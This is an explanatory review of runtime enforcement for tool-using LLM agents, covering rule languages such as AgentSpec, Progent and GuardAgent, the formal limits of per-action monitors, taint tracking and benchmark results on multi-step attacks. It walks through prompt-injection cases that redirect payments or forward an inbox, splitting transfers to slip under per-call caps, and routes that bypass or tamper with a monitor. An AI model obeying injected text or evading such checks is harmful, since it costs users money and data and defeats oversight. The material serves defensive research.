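# Runtime enforcement for LLM agents: why checking single actions misses long-run risk, and how provenance and taint tracking help

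## How an LLM agent runs and where runtime checks intervene

An LLM agent is a large language model that works on a task by repeatedly choosing tool calls and reading their results. Tools are functions that do things like search a mailbox, run code or send money, and they let a model that otherwise only produces text change files, accounts and machines. Runtime enforcement puts a separate program between the agent and its tools to inspect actions before they run and stop them if necessary. These programs usually check each action on its own, but harm can build up over many actions that each look acceptable. The danger of an action also often depends on where its data came from, which the action itself does not show.

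### The agent loop

The program around the model, known as the harness, sends the model the user's instruction and a list of available tools, and the model returns text. If that text contains a tool call (a tool's name and its arguments), the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text the model has seen so far, and sends everything back for the next step. If the call fails, the harness returns the error message to the model as another result, as in *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025). The loop ends when the model returns a final answer instead of a call, or when the harness reaches its step limit.

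*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates retrieval tools, which collect information, from execution tools, which change something outside the agent. Untrusted text mostly enters through retrieval tools and causes harm through execution tools.

The full sequence of states, actions and observations in one run is the trajectory. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, write it as states joined by actions:

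$$\tau:\quad s_0 \overset{a_0}{\longrightarrow} s_1 \overset{a_1}{\longrightarrow} s_2 \overset{a_2}{\longrightarrow} \cdots \overset{a_{n-1}}{\longrightarrow} s_n$$

Here $s_0$ might be the situation after the user has asked for a payment to Bob, $a_0$ a search for Bob's account, $s_1$ the situation once the account number has come back, and $a_1$ the transfer. In their definition, the agent forms each new state from the latest observation and chooses its next action based on that state and the user's instruction. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) instead represents the run as a list of action and observation pairs, and the next action depends on the task and the whole list. This is closer to what a harness does, since the model rereads the earlier steps each time. The difference affects how much information is available to a check on "the current state".

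A monitor can usually read only part of the trajectory, called the trace. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the trace contains the inputs and outputs of each tool call and some information about the tools' state, such as who owns an order in a shop's database. It excludes any text the model produced between calls.

Because tool results and user instructions end up in the same stream of text, a model can mistake one for the other. In a prompt injection, the model follows text in the data the agent reads as if it were an instruction. Shi and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The list says to summarise recent emails and post the summary to Slack, but one of those emails tells the reader to forward the inbox to an outside address. The model issues the call to forward the inbox,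 then posts the summary as requested, so the user sees a finished task and may notice nothing. Kim and colleagues call this indirect injection, because the attacker only plants text where the agent will fetch it. In direct injection, the attacker controls part of the user's input. Kim and colleagues also list a recent incident in which a prompt injection gave access to private GitHub repositories.

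### Checkpoints

A checkpoint is a fixed point in the agent loop where an enforcement system can inspect and stop the agent. The obvious place for one is after the model proposes a tool call and before the harness runs it. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, includes a short script that does this. The harness starts the script before any matching shell command, and the script denies the command if it contains `rm -rf`, which deletes a directory and everything in it without asking for confirmation.

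That script is a single-action check, which considers only the pending action and the current state. A history-dependent policy is a rule whose verdict on an action depends on what happened earlier in the trajectory. *Sapien* (2026) treats policies in general as conditions on whole trajectories. Both kinds of rule work only on actions that pass the checkpoint. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) counts 15 routes by which an agent's actions can take effect, several of which bypass the point where the harness dispatches tool calls.

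### AgentSpec

AgentSpec is a small language for writing rules that a harness enforces at checkpoints, and it is a good example because its parts are explicit. Wang and colleagues presented it at the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE) in April 2026. Their implementation runs inside LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, and intercepts the function that advances the loop by one step.

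Every AgentSpec rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. The language provides three general triggers: an action is about to run, the state has changed, or the agent has declared its task finished. Users can add triggers for their own domain, such as a red light for a self-driving car. The check is a list of predicates, which are true-or-false tests such as whether a shell command is destructive or whether an obstacle is within a given distance. If all the predicates are true, AgentSpec applies one or more of four enforcement actions. It can stop the run, ask the user whether to proceed, run an action the rule's author chose in advance, or tell the model that it has broken a rule and let it plan a corrective step.

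Wang and colleagues illustrate the language with a user who asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son and gets money regularly, so this should go through without fuss. A payment to some other Bob, say a new employee, should not. The rule reads:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check
    !is_to_family_member
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

The first line names the rule. The second makes AgentSpec evaluate it whenever the agent is about to call the transfer tool, and only then. The exclamation mark negates the single predicate under `check`, so the condition holds when the recipient is not a family member. AgentSpec predicates describe the bad case, so a rule counts as violated when all of its predicates are true. The line under `enforce` pauses the agent for user confirmation, and `end` closes the rule.

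Someone who can't program could check whether this rule matches the bank's policy, but not whether it works, because that depends on a Python function the rule only mentions by name. If `is_to_family_member` compares only first names, the agent could send money to the wrong person named Bob.

### How well the rules worked

Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on three kinds of agent. For an agent that writes and runs code, they used RedCode-Exec, a benchmark with 25 categories of risky instruction and 30 instructions per category, and wrote rules for each category from its description. Their abstract reports that AgentSpec prevents unsafe executions in over 90% of cases. In the detailed results, the agent refused many of the 750 instructions on its own and planned to run code in 422 cases, of which the rules flagged 333, or 79%. The abstract's figure seems to leave out two categories,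 with 58 runs in total, where the agent's code lacked the requested fault, so there was nothing to flag. Without those, the rules flagged 333 of 364 runs, or 91%. Of the 31 misses, 22 were in one category, side-channel vulnerabilities (code that leaks a secret through, for example, its running time).

Flagging a run also does not necessarily prevent harm. Flagged runs went to the user for inspection, and the authors, acting as the user, let 58 of the 333 through as harmless. Every instruction in the benchmark was risky, so the test does not measure how often the same rules would interrupt ordinary programming work.

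The test on an agent controlling a robot arm included safe tasks as well as hazardous ones. Without AgentSpec, the agent completed up to 79% of the hazardous instructions in a category (for breaking and dropping things). With AgentSpec on, it completed none in any of the ten hazard categories. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%, which seems acceptable. In eight driving scenarios that had led an autonomous vehicle to break traffic law or get stuck, rules adopted from an earlier system kept the vehicle compliant in every run.

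Kamath and colleagues tested AgentSpec on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, each with a written policy. They translated the policies into AgentSpec rules that reject tool calls that violate them. Agents running on open-weight models conformed to policy 37.79% of the time with no guardrail and 82.27% with AgentSpec, which still left more than one case in six in violation. On the shop tasks, AgentSpec also raised the share of tasks that one model, Qwen3-32B, completed within the policy from 25.52% to 37.39%. Kamath and colleagues attribute the shortfall of earlier monitors partly to the fact that those monitors cannot express some conditions, particularly on the data behind the tools, such as whether an order belongs to the customer asking about it. However, they were comparing AgentSpec with their own system, and AgentSpec's inventors might have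 written better rules.

### Where history goes in AgentSpec

Wang and colleagues state their goal in terms of the whole run. Their function $\mathcal{E}(\tau_i, a_i)$ takes the trajectory so far and the planned action and evaluates whether the two are safe, and enforcement is supposed to keep the answer "safe" at every step. Their language is much less expressive than this goal requires. Its grammar has true, false, negation and a list of predicates that must all hold, but no operator for "earlier", "not since" or "more than three times". The formal definition gives each predicate the trajectory as an argument, but they then say that a predicate requires only the current state on a state change, and only the current state and the planned action before an action.

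Sometimes a runtime check needs only the current state, because that state already reflects the relevant earlier steps. In one of the robot tasks, the agent plans to find a mug, fill it with water, pick it up, find a laptop, and pour. The last action is just "pour", and the earlier steps make it dangerous. The predicate `is_into_wettable_object` still catches it because the current state identifies the target as a laptop, which is not on the list of things one may pour water on.

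A running total is different because the pending transfer and the latest observation may not show what the agent has already sent. A rule can still use history, since predicates are Python functions, and the ones that an LLM writes for AgentSpec take the user's input and the current trajectory as parameters. To cap an agent's payments at $500 per run, someone could write a function that adds up the earlier transfers in the trajectory and compares the sum with the limit. But they would have to write this code by hand for each such rule, and the rule itself would show only a function name, which loses much of what made the language attractive. *ProbGuard* (2025), by members of the same group, takes another approach and predicts risk before a violation occurs.

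A second gap is in tracking data. One of the code agent's rules is meant to catch programs that fetch a page from an untrusted website and pass its content on. It triggers when a program satisfies two predicates, requesting an address outside an approved list and writing something to output. Both are checked against the source code, and neither establishes that the output contains the fetched content. A program that downloads an untrusted page and prints "done" would also trigger the rule. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that data-flow analysis, which traces how values move through a program, would make detection more accurate, but they consider the simpler version a sufficient first safeguard. That may be right for a single program. But if the agent fetches the page in one call and prints it in the next, neither program satisfies both predicates, and analyzing either one alone would not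 help. Following the data across calls requires marks that travel with it, known as taint.

### Progent and GuardAgent

Two other well-known systems keep some state between steps, though neither keeps a history of what the agent has done. Progent checks only the pending call's tool name and arguments against its rules, and blocks any call that no rule allows. The set of rules, called the policy, can change during the run. An LLM writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes revisions as results come in. In the email example, once the agent learns that the user's Slack handle is "alice", the policy narrows to permit messages only to that handle. A solver, a program that decides logical formulas, compares each proposed policy with the current one. If the proposal permits nothing new, it takes effect immediately. Otherwise it needs approval, so an injected email cannot quietly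 widen the agent's permissions.

The current policy is therefore Progent's only memory, and it records what the task still seems to need rather than what the agent has already done. Before drafting an update, an LLM judges whether the last call requires one, and Shi and colleagues list writing files and sending emails among the calls that do not. Progent reduced the share of successful prompt injection attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB, even though the test setup automatically approved every update that widened the agent's permissions. The first policy alone, without updates, reduced the AgentDojo figure to 2.5%, which suggests that most of the protection comes from comparing each call with the user's original request. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions the task requires, such as steering a purchase towards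 the attacker's product.

*GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses a second LLM as the checker. This LLM reads the operator's plain-language safety rules, the guarded agent's input, and the log of that agent's reasoning and action. It then drafts a plan, turns the plan into code, and runs the code to reach a verdict. For example, when a nurse asks a hospital agent a question that requires the diagnosis database, the code compares the databases in the log with those open to nurses and denies the request. With four different models as the checker, accuracy stayed above 98% on 316 hospital access cases and above 83% on 200 web tasks with rules such as "no car rental without a driving licence". *PolicyGuide* (2026) classes GuardAgent as a "single-turn admission controller", which seems fair even though GuardAgent has a memory module, because the module holds earlier guarding cases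 that the LLM uses as worked examples.

### What single-action checks do well

Runtime checks are fast. AgentSpec took 1.42 milliseconds on average to parse a rule. Evaluating its predicates took 2.83 milliseconds for the code agent, in runs that lasted 25.4 seconds, and 1.11 milliseconds for the robot, in runs that lasted 9.82 seconds. These figures exclude the wait when a rule asks a human to step in or runs the model again.

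Runtime checks are also predictable, at least when a fixed rule decides the verdict. The same call in the same state under the same policy gets the same verdict. An email with injected instructions can change what the model proposes, but it can't change how the check compares a recipient's address with a list. GuardAgent is less predictable because an LLM writes new checking code for each case.

Readable rules also make mistakes easier to find. When Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write the robot rules, 95.56% of the actions the rules flagged were unsafe, but the rules caught only 70.96% of the unsafe actions. One rule banned all pouring, even watering plants. A reviewer can spot that mistake in a few seconds, but would find it much harder to spot in a classifier's weights.

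Checking each call separately works for actions whose danger lies in the call itself. Deleting a system directory is as harmful at the first step as at the fiftieth, so a script that searches for `rm -rf` can ignore the earlier steps. Whether a payment, refund or email is acceptable often depends on what happened earlier in the run. When identical calls need different verdicts after different histories, a check that ignores the history will get some of them wrong. *PolicyGuard* (2026) states this limit formally.

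## What a check on one action cannot decide

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) compares two runs of a banking agent from the AgentDojo benchmark. In both, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run, the inbox holds a supplier's invoice, the lookup returns the supplier's account number from an earlier payment, and the agent pays that account. In the attacked run, an email contains an injected instruction to "pay the March difference". The lookup returns the same transactions, but the agent sends the money to an account number that appears only in the email.

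The check cannot tell the runs apart by the type of the final call, because both end in a transfer. The arguments don't help much either, because both account numbers are plausible and neither shows where the agent found it. The check could query the bank's records, which would catch this attack, but only because the bank happens to keep the relevant history. It would then also block the first payment to a real supplier whose details arrived by email.

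### Ten transfers of 900

Suppose a bank limits each transfer to 1,000, and an agent makes ten transfers of 900 to the same account. A single-action check allows every transfer because each is under the limit, so the agent moves 9,000 in total. No per-transfer limit above zero caps the total, because the agent can make more transfers. With a limit of 100, for example, it can move the same sum in 90 transfers.

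Capping the total requires memory, though not much. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, describes a rule for an email and payments assistant that limits how much each recipient can receive in a day. The monitor keeps one counter for each pair of recipient $k$ and day $w$, and allows a transfer of $v$ only if the total stays within the cap $c$:

$$\text{spent}_{k,w} + v \le c$$

With a cap of 5,000, the first five transfers of 900 bring the counter to 4,500. The sixth would bring it to 5,400, so the monitor blocks it. The date has to come from a trusted clock, because an agent that could supply its own date could start a new counter at any time.

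This rule still misses some ways of splitting the money. If the ten transfers go to ten different accounts, each account's counter reads 900 and every transfer passes. A second counter for the total across recipients would catch that, but not if the agent also spreads the transfers over ten days. Keeping track of past transfers helps only if the rule's author anticipated which total would matter.

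### Four classes of policy

Kekatos and colleagues sort policies into four classes by what the verdict depends on. The classes differ in what a monitor has to remember.

| Class | Example | What the monitor must remember |
|---|---|---|
| Action-local | No transfer above 1,000 | Nothing beyond the pending call |
| Relational over history | Pay only accounts that appear in earlier account data | Every account number in that data so far |
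| Timed | Export a file only if the user consented in the last 24 hours | The time of the latest consent for each file |
| Dependent on meaning | No personal information in emails to unapproved addresses | Possibly nothing, but the monitor has to interpret the text |

For relational policies, the monitor has to remember which object each earlier event concerned. If the agent may delete only files the user has approved for deletion, the monitor needs a list of those files, which grows with the run. With only a single flag for "the user has approved a deletion", approval to delete one file would let the agent delete any other.

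A monitor also needs a clock to enforce timed policies. Kekatos and colleagues describe a rule that allows an agent to export data only if the user has consented in the previous 24 hours. In their example, the user consents at hours 0 and 50, and the agent exports the same data at hours 12, 48 and 60. The three calls are identical, but only the one at hour 48 breaks the rule. They wrote this log themselves because the attack benchmarks they examined record no timestamps, so it shows what such rules can express rather than how often they would matter. Another of their rules allows at most two adjustments of a device in any six hours, which a monitor can enforce by remembering the times of the last two. A daily cap on transfers needs both a clock and a running total.

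When the verdict depends on the meaning of text, a longer memory may not help at all. Kekatos and colleagues find that roughly 29% of the cases in STAC, a benchmark of multi-step attacks, are harmful only in their text. Deciding whether an email contains personal information takes judgement, and the judge is usually another model, which sometimes raises false alarms and sometimes misses violations. Ray uses a standard result from statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, to show that for any given information there is a best achievable trade-off between these errors, which no combination of judges working from that information can beat. This version of the result assumes that blocking a call doesn't affect what the agent proposes next. That assumption often fails, because agents respond to errors by trying something else.

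In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies and judged runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety rules on agents. But they found that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons, which are the easier cases. They rated the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of their nine main claims, so the survey is a better guide to what researchers have tried than to how well it works.

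### What a monitor can enforce by watching one run

Computer scientists worked out the limits of such monitors well before LLM agents existed. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considered monitors that watch the steps of a single run and halt it if the next step would violate the policy. These monitors have no information about future steps, or about other runs that could have happened instead. Schneider showed that they can enforce at most safety properties, which are policies that forbid some identifiable bad event.

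The monitor observes only one run, so the policy must judge each run without reference to any other. The monitor has no access to future steps, so it can't allow a violation on the assumption that later steps will make up for it. Once a partial run is unacceptable, every continuation must therefore be unacceptable too. The monitor also has to intervene at a definite moment, so every bad run must become recognisably bad after finitely many steps. A policy that meets these three conditions is a safety property.

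The cap on transfers qualifies, because one particular transfer takes the total over the limit and nothing the agent does later can change that. A rule can therefore depend on past actions and still qualify, and Basin et al. (2012) place history-based access control in the same class. Ray gives an example of a rule that doesn't qualify, which is that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. The agent might always confirm later, so no finite run proves a violation. A monitor could enforce this rule if it could hold the payment back until the confirmation arrived, but a gate that must allow or block the payment immediately cannot.

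A monitor also can't enforce some safety properties, which is why Schneider's result includes the words "at most". One of his examples is a rule that nobody may be denied a resource for more than a certain number of seconds. The violation is easy to recognise, but halting the program doesn't prevent it, because time keeps passing. Similarly, a monitor can block an export when the user's consent is too old, but stopping an agent can't make it answer a customer within the hour.

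Schneider describes the enforceable policies with security automata. A security automaton has a set of states $Q$, some of them initial, a set of input symbols $I$ that represent the steps of the run, and a transition function

$$\delta : Q \times I \to 2^{Q}$$

which gives the set of states that the automaton may enter from a given state after a given step. The automaton starts with its set of initial states as the current set $Q'$. On each step $s$, it replaces $Q'$ with all the states it can reach from there:

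$$Q' \leftarrow \bigcup_{q \in Q'} \delta(q, s)$$

If the result is empty, the automaton has no permitted move and rejects the run. The monitor makes this calculation before each step takes effect and halts the program if the automaton would reject.

Schneider's first example forbids sending messages after reading a file, and its automaton needs only two states. The automaton starts in "no file read" and moves to "file read" when the program reads a file. From then on it accepts every step except a send, because "file read" has no transition for sends. An automaton can enforce the cap on transfers by using the amount transferred so far as its state, with a transition for each transfer that keeps the total within the cap. Security automata may have infinitely many states, but Schneider thought practical policies would need only modest storage.

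Ray proves a corresponding result for tool calls. Ray's gate checks each call before it runs and can block it while letting the agent continue, whereas Schneider's monitor ends the run. The gate can stop every violation without interfering with a compliant run if and only if the policy is a safety property and the gate has enough memory to recognise which partial runs are still acceptable. This assumes correct answers to any questions about the meaning of text. If a rule depends on whether an email contains personal information, the guarantee is only as reliable as whatever makes that judgment.

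### Comparing runs that could have happened

Restrictions on information flow fall outside what these monitors can enforce exactly. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, introduced a basic condition of this kind called noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see. To check this for a group $G$ and a user $u$, take any sequence of commands $w$, form a second sequence $p_G(w)$ by deleting every command from $G$, and compare what $u$ sees in each case. Noninterference requires that

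$$\text{out}_u(w) = \text{out}_u(p_G(w)) \quad \text{for every } w$$

For an agent, $G$ could be everyone who can send it email, and the output could be the payments it makes. The condition then requires the agent to make the same payments whether or not the emails arrive. This would rule out the attack on the banking agent, but also the legitimate payment if the agent paid the supplier because of the invoice. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, considers noninterference too strong because a useful agent has to let untrusted content influence what it does. A useful agent may also need to disclose some of the user's private data.

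A more practical policy specifies which information may affect the output. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that schedules a team meeting. The user lets it share when they are free or busy, but not why. Suppose the user is free on Tuesday and Thursday and busy on Wednesday. If Wednesday's appointment is an ordinary meeting, the assistant offers Tuesday. If it is a confidential interview, the assistant offers Thursday. Both offers are true and mention only times the user agreed to share, but someone who knew the pattern could learn about the interview from the choice of day.

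Pandey and colleagues express the policy as a condition on every pair of runs $t$ and $t'$:

$$\text{low}(t)=\text{low}(t') \,\land\, D(\text{hi}(t))=D(\text{hi}(t')) \;\Rightarrow\; \alpha(\text{obs}(t))=\alpha(\text{obs}(t'))$$

Here $\text{low}$ is the non-sensitive input, including the declared purpose, and $\text{hi}$ is the sensitive context, in this case the full calendar. The function $D$ extracts the part of the calendar that the assistant may use for that purpose, which is the free and busy times. $\text{obs}$ is what the assistant discloses, and $\alpha$ keeps the details of it that matter to the policy, such as the days offered. If two runs agree on everything that may influence the offer, they must produce the same offer.

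A monitor that sees only the Thursday offer cannot detect the leak, because an assistant that always offered Thursday would have produced the same run without leaking anything. This assistant leaks because it would have offered Tuesday if Wednesday's appointment had been different, and the monitor never observes that other run.

Clarkson and Schneider make this precise in *Hyperproperties* (2009). They describe a system by the set $T$ of all its possible runs, or traces. A trace property is a set of traces $P$, and the system satisfies it if every trace in $T$ is also in $P$ ($T \subseteq P$). A hyperproperty $\mathbf{H}$ is a set of sets of traces, and the system satisfies it if $T$ itself is a member of $\mathbf{H}$ ($T \in \mathbf{H}$). A hyperproperty can therefore restrict how runs relate to one another.

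They also give an example of why the distinction matters. A program nondeterministically outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so they are independent of the secret. If we keep only the runs that output the secret bit, the resulting program leaks the secret every time. Independence is therefore not a trace property, because removing runs from a system that satisfies a trace property never makes it violate that property, so no test applied to each run separately can express the policy.

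Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor which checks an agent's runs one at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot detect any violation of their purpose condition. A run is always consistent with itself, so any single run satisfies the condition when taken alone. A monitor without false alarms must therefore accept every run. This holds whatever method the monitor uses, even a much better language model.

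The theorem rules out only monitors that catch leaks like the calendar one without stopping any harmless runs, and practical monitors do raise false alarms. A monitor could catch the calendar leak by blocking every offer made after the assistant reads the reasons for appointments, but it would block harmless offers too. Applying the theorem to a real agent also requires someone to choose $D$ and $\alpha$, which Pandey and colleagues acknowledge can take substantial human judgement.

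For some hyperproperties, a monitor can avoid this limit by looking at several runs together. Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty $k$-safety if every violation can be shown with at most $k$ finite traces. The calendar condition is 2-safety because one pair of offers is enough to show a violation. Clarkson and Schneider show that checking a $k$-safety hyperproperty of a system is equivalent to checking an ordinary safety property of $k$ copies of the system running side by side. A monitor would therefore run the scheduling assistant on the real calendar and on a copy with a different reason for Wednesday's appointment, then compare the offers.

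Randomness makes this comparison harder for LLM agents, since two runs may differ even when the secret had no influence. Pandey and colleagues show that any single observed run could have come from either a safe agent or a leaky one. Repeated runs with different secrets give statistical evidence, but not certainty. Formal work on agents therefore uses probabilistic properties. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which defines a small formal language for agent programs, gives a probabilistic guarantee. *PACE* (2026), a system that enforces rules on tool calls, uses probabilistic noninterference as a standard for comparison but does not claim to achieve it.

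Pandey and colleagues also tested whether comparing runs helps in practice. They used a solver to construct a pair of runs that violated the purpose condition, then showed them to nine language models. The models approved almost everything when they judged each action separately, blocking the violating runs about as often as a harmless control, but they flagged the violation when they saw both runs together. This fits the theory, but the test gave the models the most informative second run, which a deployed monitor would have to find or generate. None of the six guardrails that Pandey and colleagues surveyed compares runs. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) describes how Stein and colleagues look for misuse across sets of 10 to 600 recorded traces. This avoids rerunning the agent but works only if the records contain the relevant evidence.

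### Taint tracking as a stand-in

Taint tracking replaces the comparison between runs with a rule about one run. The monitor marks data at a source, such as an inbox or a secret file, and copies the mark to anything derived from that data. It then checks for marks at a sink, such as a transfer or an outgoing email. The rule that no marked value reaches the sink is a safety property, so a monitor can enforce it during the run.

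This rule is not equivalent to noninterference. Schneider notes in a footnote that monitors that claim to prevent information flow actually enforce a different policy, which implies that no such flow occurs. That policy is stricter, so it also blocks some harmless runs. For example, if an agent reads a secret file and a public one, then writes a summary using only the public file, a conservative tracker still marks the summary as secret because it can't determine which file the text came from.

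The stand-in can also fail in the other direction, depending on what it tracks. Simple taint tracking follows values as a program copies or transforms them, but information can also pass through a choice:

```
if reason == "confidential interview":
    offer("Thursday")
else:
    offer("Tuesday")
```

Neither offer contains any part of `reason`, so a tracker that follows only values marks neither. The scheduling assistant may never run code like this, but its choice of day can depend on the secret in the same way. To cover such cases, the tracker would also have to mark anything that depended on a marked value. Pandey and colleagues note that this would reject nearly every disclosure after the agent reads unauthorised context, including harmless ones. Taint tracking is therefore conservative, meaning it blocks too much rather than too little, only if it marks data this broadly.

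Such a blunt rule can still be useful. Dongol analyses a "fence" that, once the agent reads untrusted content, permanently withdraws the tools an injection could use. It resembles Schneider's two-state automaton, which forbids sending after reading. Dongol uses relative security as the security condition, rather than noninterference. Relative security comes from research on speculative execution, in which processors run instructions before knowing whether they are needed. The fence satisfies this condition however the model behaves, provided that each injection consists of a single call and the model follows injections on a schedule fixed in advance. The drawback is that an agent behind the fence can't read an invoice and then pay it.

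### Missing history, missing origins and unseen actions

People who say a runtime check lacks context may mean any of several problems, and fixing one won't necessarily fix the others.

In the split-transfer example, a check on one call lacks the history of earlier transfers. Each call shows its own amount and recipient, so a monitor with a reliable log of those transfers has all the information it needs, without tracking where the amounts came from.

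In the banking pair, the missing information is the origin of the account number. A complete list of calls would not be enough, since the agent makes the same calls in the same order in both runs. The monitor also needs the results of those calls and a way to trace the account number to the result that supplied it. Searching earlier results for the number is a reasonable start, but an attacker may be able to write to those results. In tests by Kekatos and colleagues, one planted line formatted like an account record defeated a simple version of this check on 94% of the banking runs it would otherwise have flagged.

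A monitor can also fail because it never observes the action. Suppose the agent writes a script that contacts the bank directly, without the transfer tool. Money then leaves the account while the counter stays at zero, and improving the rule would not help. Schneider likewise notes in his file-reading example that the automaton's definition of "send" has to cover every way the program can send a message, including obscure ones. For LLM agents, the 15 routes that Toyoda and colleagues counted suggest that this requirement is hard to meet. Schneider also requires that the program be unable to alter the monitor's variables. An agent with unrestricted shell access might be able to change the counter if it is an ordinary file on the same machine.

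These problems can occur together. A payment from an unmonitored script could use an account number from an injected email and take the day's total over the cap. Logging the script's payments would correct the total but would not show where the account number came from.

### What a stateful rule engine can do

Developers of rule engines could reply that an ordinary engine with some stored variables can handle many of these cases. It could add each transfer to a running total, keep a set of known payees, or record when the user last gave consent. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a stateful rule engine could implement their payee check procedurally, and that some existing engines already maintain state.

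This reply seems right, and AgentSpec's Python predicates already allow such checks. But an engine that adds up earlier transfers is no longer checking each action on its own, so accepting the reply means accepting that single-action checks are insufficient. Someone still has to decide which facts to store and when to update or reset them.

Extra state also doesn't help if the monitor's records are incomplete or an attacker can forge them. The calendar example would still require comparing runs, because the result of Pandey and colleagues applies even to a monitor with unlimited memory of a single run.

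The reasons to use a dedicated policy language for ordinary history checks are convenience and reliability. Kekatos and colleagues argue that custom code is hard to audit, reuse or verify, whereas a declarative rule has a fixed meaning that a general-purpose monitor can evaluate. This may not matter much for a single cap on payments, because most developers would probably find a few lines of Python easier to review than a formula in temporal logic. It matters more when many rules affect one another. The benchmark policy used by *Tether* (2026), a stateful policy engine for agents, has 24 rules, seven of them for protecting secrets, as well as many allowlists and exemptions for particular file paths.

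*Tether* includes a method for checking such a policy before anyone relies on it. The user supplies the policy, a starting state and a description of a bad state that should be unreachable. A language model tries either to prove that no sequence of actions leads to the bad state or to find one that does. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verifies any proof the model writes, so a mistaken one doesn't count as a guarantee.

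How far a policy can be analyzed automatically depends on what its rules can store. Ray shows that if a policy can use two counters that go down as well as up, no algorithm can decide in every case even whether the policy is trivial. For a restricted class of policies whose counters only go up, an algorithm can decide this, though it may need a lot of computation. That class covers spending caps and the withdrawal of a user's permission, so a rule language can support the split-transfer check and still allow this kind of analysis.

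## Measured failures when harm is spread over many steps

When no rule forbids a harmful sequence of actions, the agent's own model has to notice it, or a guard model does, which is a separate model that labels requests, actions or whole runs as safe or unsafe. In experiments, both often miss harm that builds up over several steps. There is a lot of evidence for this when an adversary plans the sequence, good evidence when a user splits one harmful request into parts, and very little when an agent drifts into harm without an attacker. It is also uncertain whether these failures happen because the models can't see earlier steps.

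### Adversaries who plan the sequence

In *STAC*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) built 483 chains of two to six tool calls that end in harm, such as the loss of the only copy of a patent application. Every call except the last is meant to look harmless by itself. An automated pipeline wrote the chains and ran them in their environments to confirm that the calls worked.

Li and colleagues gave each agent a written history in which it had already carried out the early steps, instead of having it carry them out. GPT-4.1 then played the attacker, with up to three turns to get the agent to make the last call, and also judged the results. The agents almost never refused. The attack succeeded in 91.2% of cases on average across eight agents, and in over 90% against every agent except Magistral-Small (77.8%), which sometimes lacked the skill to finish the task.

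The agents complied even though they had the whole conversation in their input, so missing history did not cause the failure. The result is about how well models use history. Li and colleagues did not test a check that sees only the pending call.

On 390 of the chains, the agents did the harmful thing 72.8% of the time when asked once, with no earlier conversation, compared with 95.1% for the full attack on the same final goals. This 22-point gap overstates the effect of the earlier conversation, because the full attack was allowed up to three tries. Against GPT-4.1, the second and third tries raised success from 87.4% to 93.4% on the full set, so retries probably explain some of the gap but not most of it.

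The last call in a chain is often recognisable too. Kekatos and colleagues replayed the chains through their temporal monitors, which flagged the last call in 71.8% of chains, mostly because it was a risky type of action. The monitors raised an alarm before that call in only 11.8% of chains.

Li and colleagues tried five defences on GPT-4.1, all of them delivered through the agent's prompt:

| Defence | Attack success after one turn | After three turns |
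|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 93.4% |
| Mark the user's text with a special character | 85.3% | 92.5% |
| List ten kinds of failure to avoid | 85.1% | 93.2% |
| Summarise the user's intent over the whole conversation | 79.3% | 87.0% |
| Weigh harms and benefits before each call | 58.6% | 86.7% |
| Add safety guidelines learned from earlier attacks (ToolShield) | 68.5% | 78.1% |

The instructions to summarise and to weigh harms both direct the agent to the earlier conversation. Weighing harms greatly reduced the attacker's success on the first turn, but the attacker regained most of that loss by the third. These figures come from single runs, so the smaller differences may be noise. Giving the attacker the exact wording of a defence lowered the attacker's success by 7 to 10 points. Li and colleagues think the attacker gave up its natural-looking build-up and argued with the defence instead,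 which gave the agent new reasons to refuse.

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents against a wider range of attacks, using 644 cases in 28 simulated environments. The attacker is either the user or someone who controls content that the agent reads. When a malicious user led the agent to a harmful result through calls that each looked harmless, the attack succeeded in 73.3% of cases against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and over 90% against each of the other agents. Trying to persuade Claude to carry out a harmful task as a whole worked much less often, in 27.2% of cases. Attacks that planted false entries in an agent's long-term memory succeeded in 35% to 67% of cases. The paper's overall figure for GPT-5.1 is 69.9%, which doesn't match the 60.2% average of its five attack types.

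They also compared long prompt injections with short ones. The short version is one fixed message, and the long version plants text over several turns:

| Agent | One message | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 81.9% | 93.1% |
| Llama-3.1 | 50.7% | 86.8% |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.1% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0% | 43.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

The long version also adapts to the agent's replies, so this comparison can't separate the effect of length from that of adaptation. Jiang and colleagues varied the two separately on GPT-4o and Qwen-3, and found that extra turns raised attack success more than extra rounds of refining the text did, though each extra turn also gives the attack another chance to succeed.

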